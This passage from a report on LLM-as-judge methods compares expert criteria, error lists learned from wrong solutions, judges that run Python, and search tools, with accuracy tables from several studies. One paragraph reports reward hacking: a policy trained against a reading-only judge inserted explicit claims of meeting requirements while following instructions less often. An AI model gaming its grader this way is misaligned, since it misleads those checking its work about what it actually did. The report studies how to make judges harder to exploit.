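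A criterion helps much less if it only names what to assess. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o had the committee's categories, but a judge can't tell from "legal provisions" which provisions matter. The committee complained, for example, that one judgment confused a ban on supplementing documents, in Article 107(3) of the procurement law, with the question of whether the offer met the requirements. An expert could turn this into the criterion "treats the ban on supplementing documents as the central issue", which a judge could check without knowing the law. The correct analysis in GPT-4o's prompt presumably contained the same information, but GPT-4o had to work out what to look for. It is an open question whether more specific criteria would have brought its marks closer to the committee's.

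Experts also can't anticipate every mistake. A criterion about Article 107(3) would not detect an invented Article 514(4), one of the errors in the exam. The criterion "every cited provision exists" would cover it, but only a judge with access to the statute can apply it. This may partly explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' policies, trained on lists of things to include, wrote more complete answers that were less factually correct.

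A judge can misread an answer even when the criteria state every fact, as Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did in Zhu's test with science checklists.

### Criteria learned from labelled errors

Instead of asking experts what could go wrong, a developer can collect mistakes that models have already made. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, do this in three steps:

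1. A model attempts problems with known answers, and the developer keeps the wrong solutions.
2. Another model reads each wrong solution together with the correct answer and describes the error in a sentence. It adds a keyword for the kind of problem in which the error can occur and instructions for recognising it.
3. To assess a new solution, the judge first picks the keywords that apply and then checks the errors listed under them. If any of these errors is present, it rejects the solution.

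The wrong solution to the counting problem might produce an entry with the keyword "overlapping sets" and the description "subtracts the multiples of the product instead of the multiples of the least common multiple". This entry also applies to a problem about the multiples of 6 and 9, which overlap in the multiples of 18, not 54. It doesn't solve the new problem, but the judge can use it to find the step to check.

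Weir and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to compile 234 to 296 errors for each of three technical subjects and to act as the judge. They later made another list for philosophy and psychology. The table's last column follows from the balanced accuracies they report.

| Subject | Wrong solutions rejected, without → with list | Right solutions accepted, without → with list |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 12% → 63% | 100% → 72% |
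| Mathematics | 16% → 61% | 91% → 56% |
| Chemical engineering | 78% → 83% | 58% → 60% |
| Philosophy and psychology | 23% → 34% | 92% → 79% |

The judge accepted almost every solution in code and mathematics until it was given the list, which led it to catch most of the wrong solutions but also reject many right ones. About three quarters of the mathematical solutions tested were right, so the share of correct verdicts in mathematics fell from about 73% to 57%. A judge that looks for many possible errors is likely to find one that seems to fit. Some of the errors it finds may be real but harmless, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

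Balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 12 points in the technical subjects and stayed the same in philosophy and psychology. Weir and colleagues suggest that the two fields have very different kinds of error and that it is hard to tell which solutions are right without expert labels. The test sets are small, with 73 solutions for code. The gain on code also didn't carry over to Qwen3-235B. When that model both compiled the list and judged, balanced accuracy on code fell from 63% to 54%, although it rose by 2 points in mathematics and 7 in chemical engineering.

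The main remaining difficulty is recognising a known error in a new text. Weir and colleagues had the judge assess the same solutions they had used to compile the lists. The lists should have contained an error from every wrong solution, but the judge rejected only 44% of the wrong solutions in code, 43% in mathematics and 66% in chemical engineering.

The lists were still useful in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with a small model, Amazon Nova Lite, as the judge. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 10.5% with the judge alone, to 15.2% when the judge used the list, and to 16.1% with a program that compared results with the known answers. Compiling the list took 200 wrong solutions, while the program needed an answer for each of about 1,400 training problems. These accuracy figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers tested each policy on the same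 340 problems during training and reported its best score.

### Running code

A judge can avoid some errors of reading and calculation by running a program. For the counting problem, it could write a loop that goes through the numbers from 1 to 100 and counts those divisible by 4 or by 6. The loop returns 33, and the judge doesn't need to think about the numbers divisible by both. The judge still has to translate the question correctly, because a program that excludes those numbers returns 25.

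The first of ReVeR's two models reads only the task and writes the criteria, so the candidate answers can't influence them. The second model judges each answer separately. It can run up to three Python programs and read their output before giving a verdict on each criterion. Liu and Wang trained both models to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model. They kept its criteria and verdicts only when the preferred answer in a labelled pair had received the higher score, which happened in 73% of cases. In these examples, the larger model ran a program in 59% of its judgments.

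The table shows how often different judges chose the better of two answers. IFBench, like IFEval, consists of instructions that a program can check. The last two columns cover parts of JudgeBench.

| Judge | IFEval | IFBench | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM, 8B, no code | 70.8% | 65.9% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B, no code | 60.2% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
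| ReVeR before training | 70.7% | 61.9% | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| ReVeR after imitation | 81.4% | 73.8% | 59.3% | 71.6% |
| ReVeR, rubric writer also trained by reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 75.9% | 64.4% | 72.9% |

ReVeR clearly outperforms both other judges on instructions that a program can check. On knowledge and reasoning, it does worse than the larger model, which reasons at length but runs no code. This is to be expected, because code can count words but can't supply facts the judge is missing.

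The comparisons separate the stages of training, but none tests the same judge with and without Python, so they don't show exactly how much the tool contributes. Access to Python is not enough by itself, because the untrained model also had it and did no better on IFEval than Rubric-ARM. But TIR-Judge, another trained judge that runs code, scored 83.0% on IFEval with 8 billion parameters. Two separately trained judges that run code did much better on IFEval than the judges that don't, which suggests that the tool accounts for part of the gain.

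Averaging five judgments for each answer raised ReVeR's accuracy further. For the version trained only by imitation, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 87.2% on reasoning but only from 59.3% to 65.9% on knowledge. Part of both gains may come from breaking ties, since a tie counts as an error in this test. The smaller gain on knowledge fits the earlier results on voting, which can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

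Code can also make a judge harder to exploit. When Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM as the judge, 56 of its 541 answers to IFEval instructions contained explicit claims to meet the requirements, compared with one from the untrained policy. The trained policy also followed the instructions less often than the untrained one. The policies trained with ReVeR made at most two such claims. A statement about an answer's length may sway a judge that only reads the answer, but it doesn't affect a program that counts the words.

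Running code helps only with criteria that a calculation can decide. In the RubricBench case about savings with no stated interest rate, ReVeR's judge correctly marked down the answer that assumed 3%. That answer gave about $337,000, but 120,000 × 1.03³⁰ is about $291,000. No calculation can show whether the answer should have assumed a rate at all. ReVeR's criteria allowed an answer to assume one if it said so, while the experts wanted it to ask for the rate.

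### Searching for evidence

ReVeR's judge can't look anything up. For the college recommendation with the letter p, one of ReVeR's criteria required all claims about the college's accreditation to be accurate. Both answers met this criterion because neither named a college. An answer that named a suitable one could fail, because ReVeR's instructions require the judge to treat a requirement as unmet when there isn't enough evidence for it. A judge without a search tool may therefore favor answers that say nothing specific on this criterion.

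With a search tool, the judge could check whether the college is accredited or whether Article 514(4) exists. Karp and colleagues didn't give their judge such a tool, but they found that search helped GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice part of the exam. On 249 questions from past exams, its score rose from 77.9% without search to 88.4% with the best search system. On the 50 questions of the 2025 exam, the same system added only two percentage points, while a simpler one that included the answer options in its search added twelve. Given the same passages from the simpler system, GPT-4.1 scored 84% and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 54%.

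In the written judgments, the models sometimes cited provisions from unrelated statutes, because the search system selected texts by how similar their wording was to the case. A judge with the same search system could find such a provision, confirm that it exists and accept the citation. To notice that the provision doesn't apply, it would need some of the legal knowledge that the search was meant to replace.
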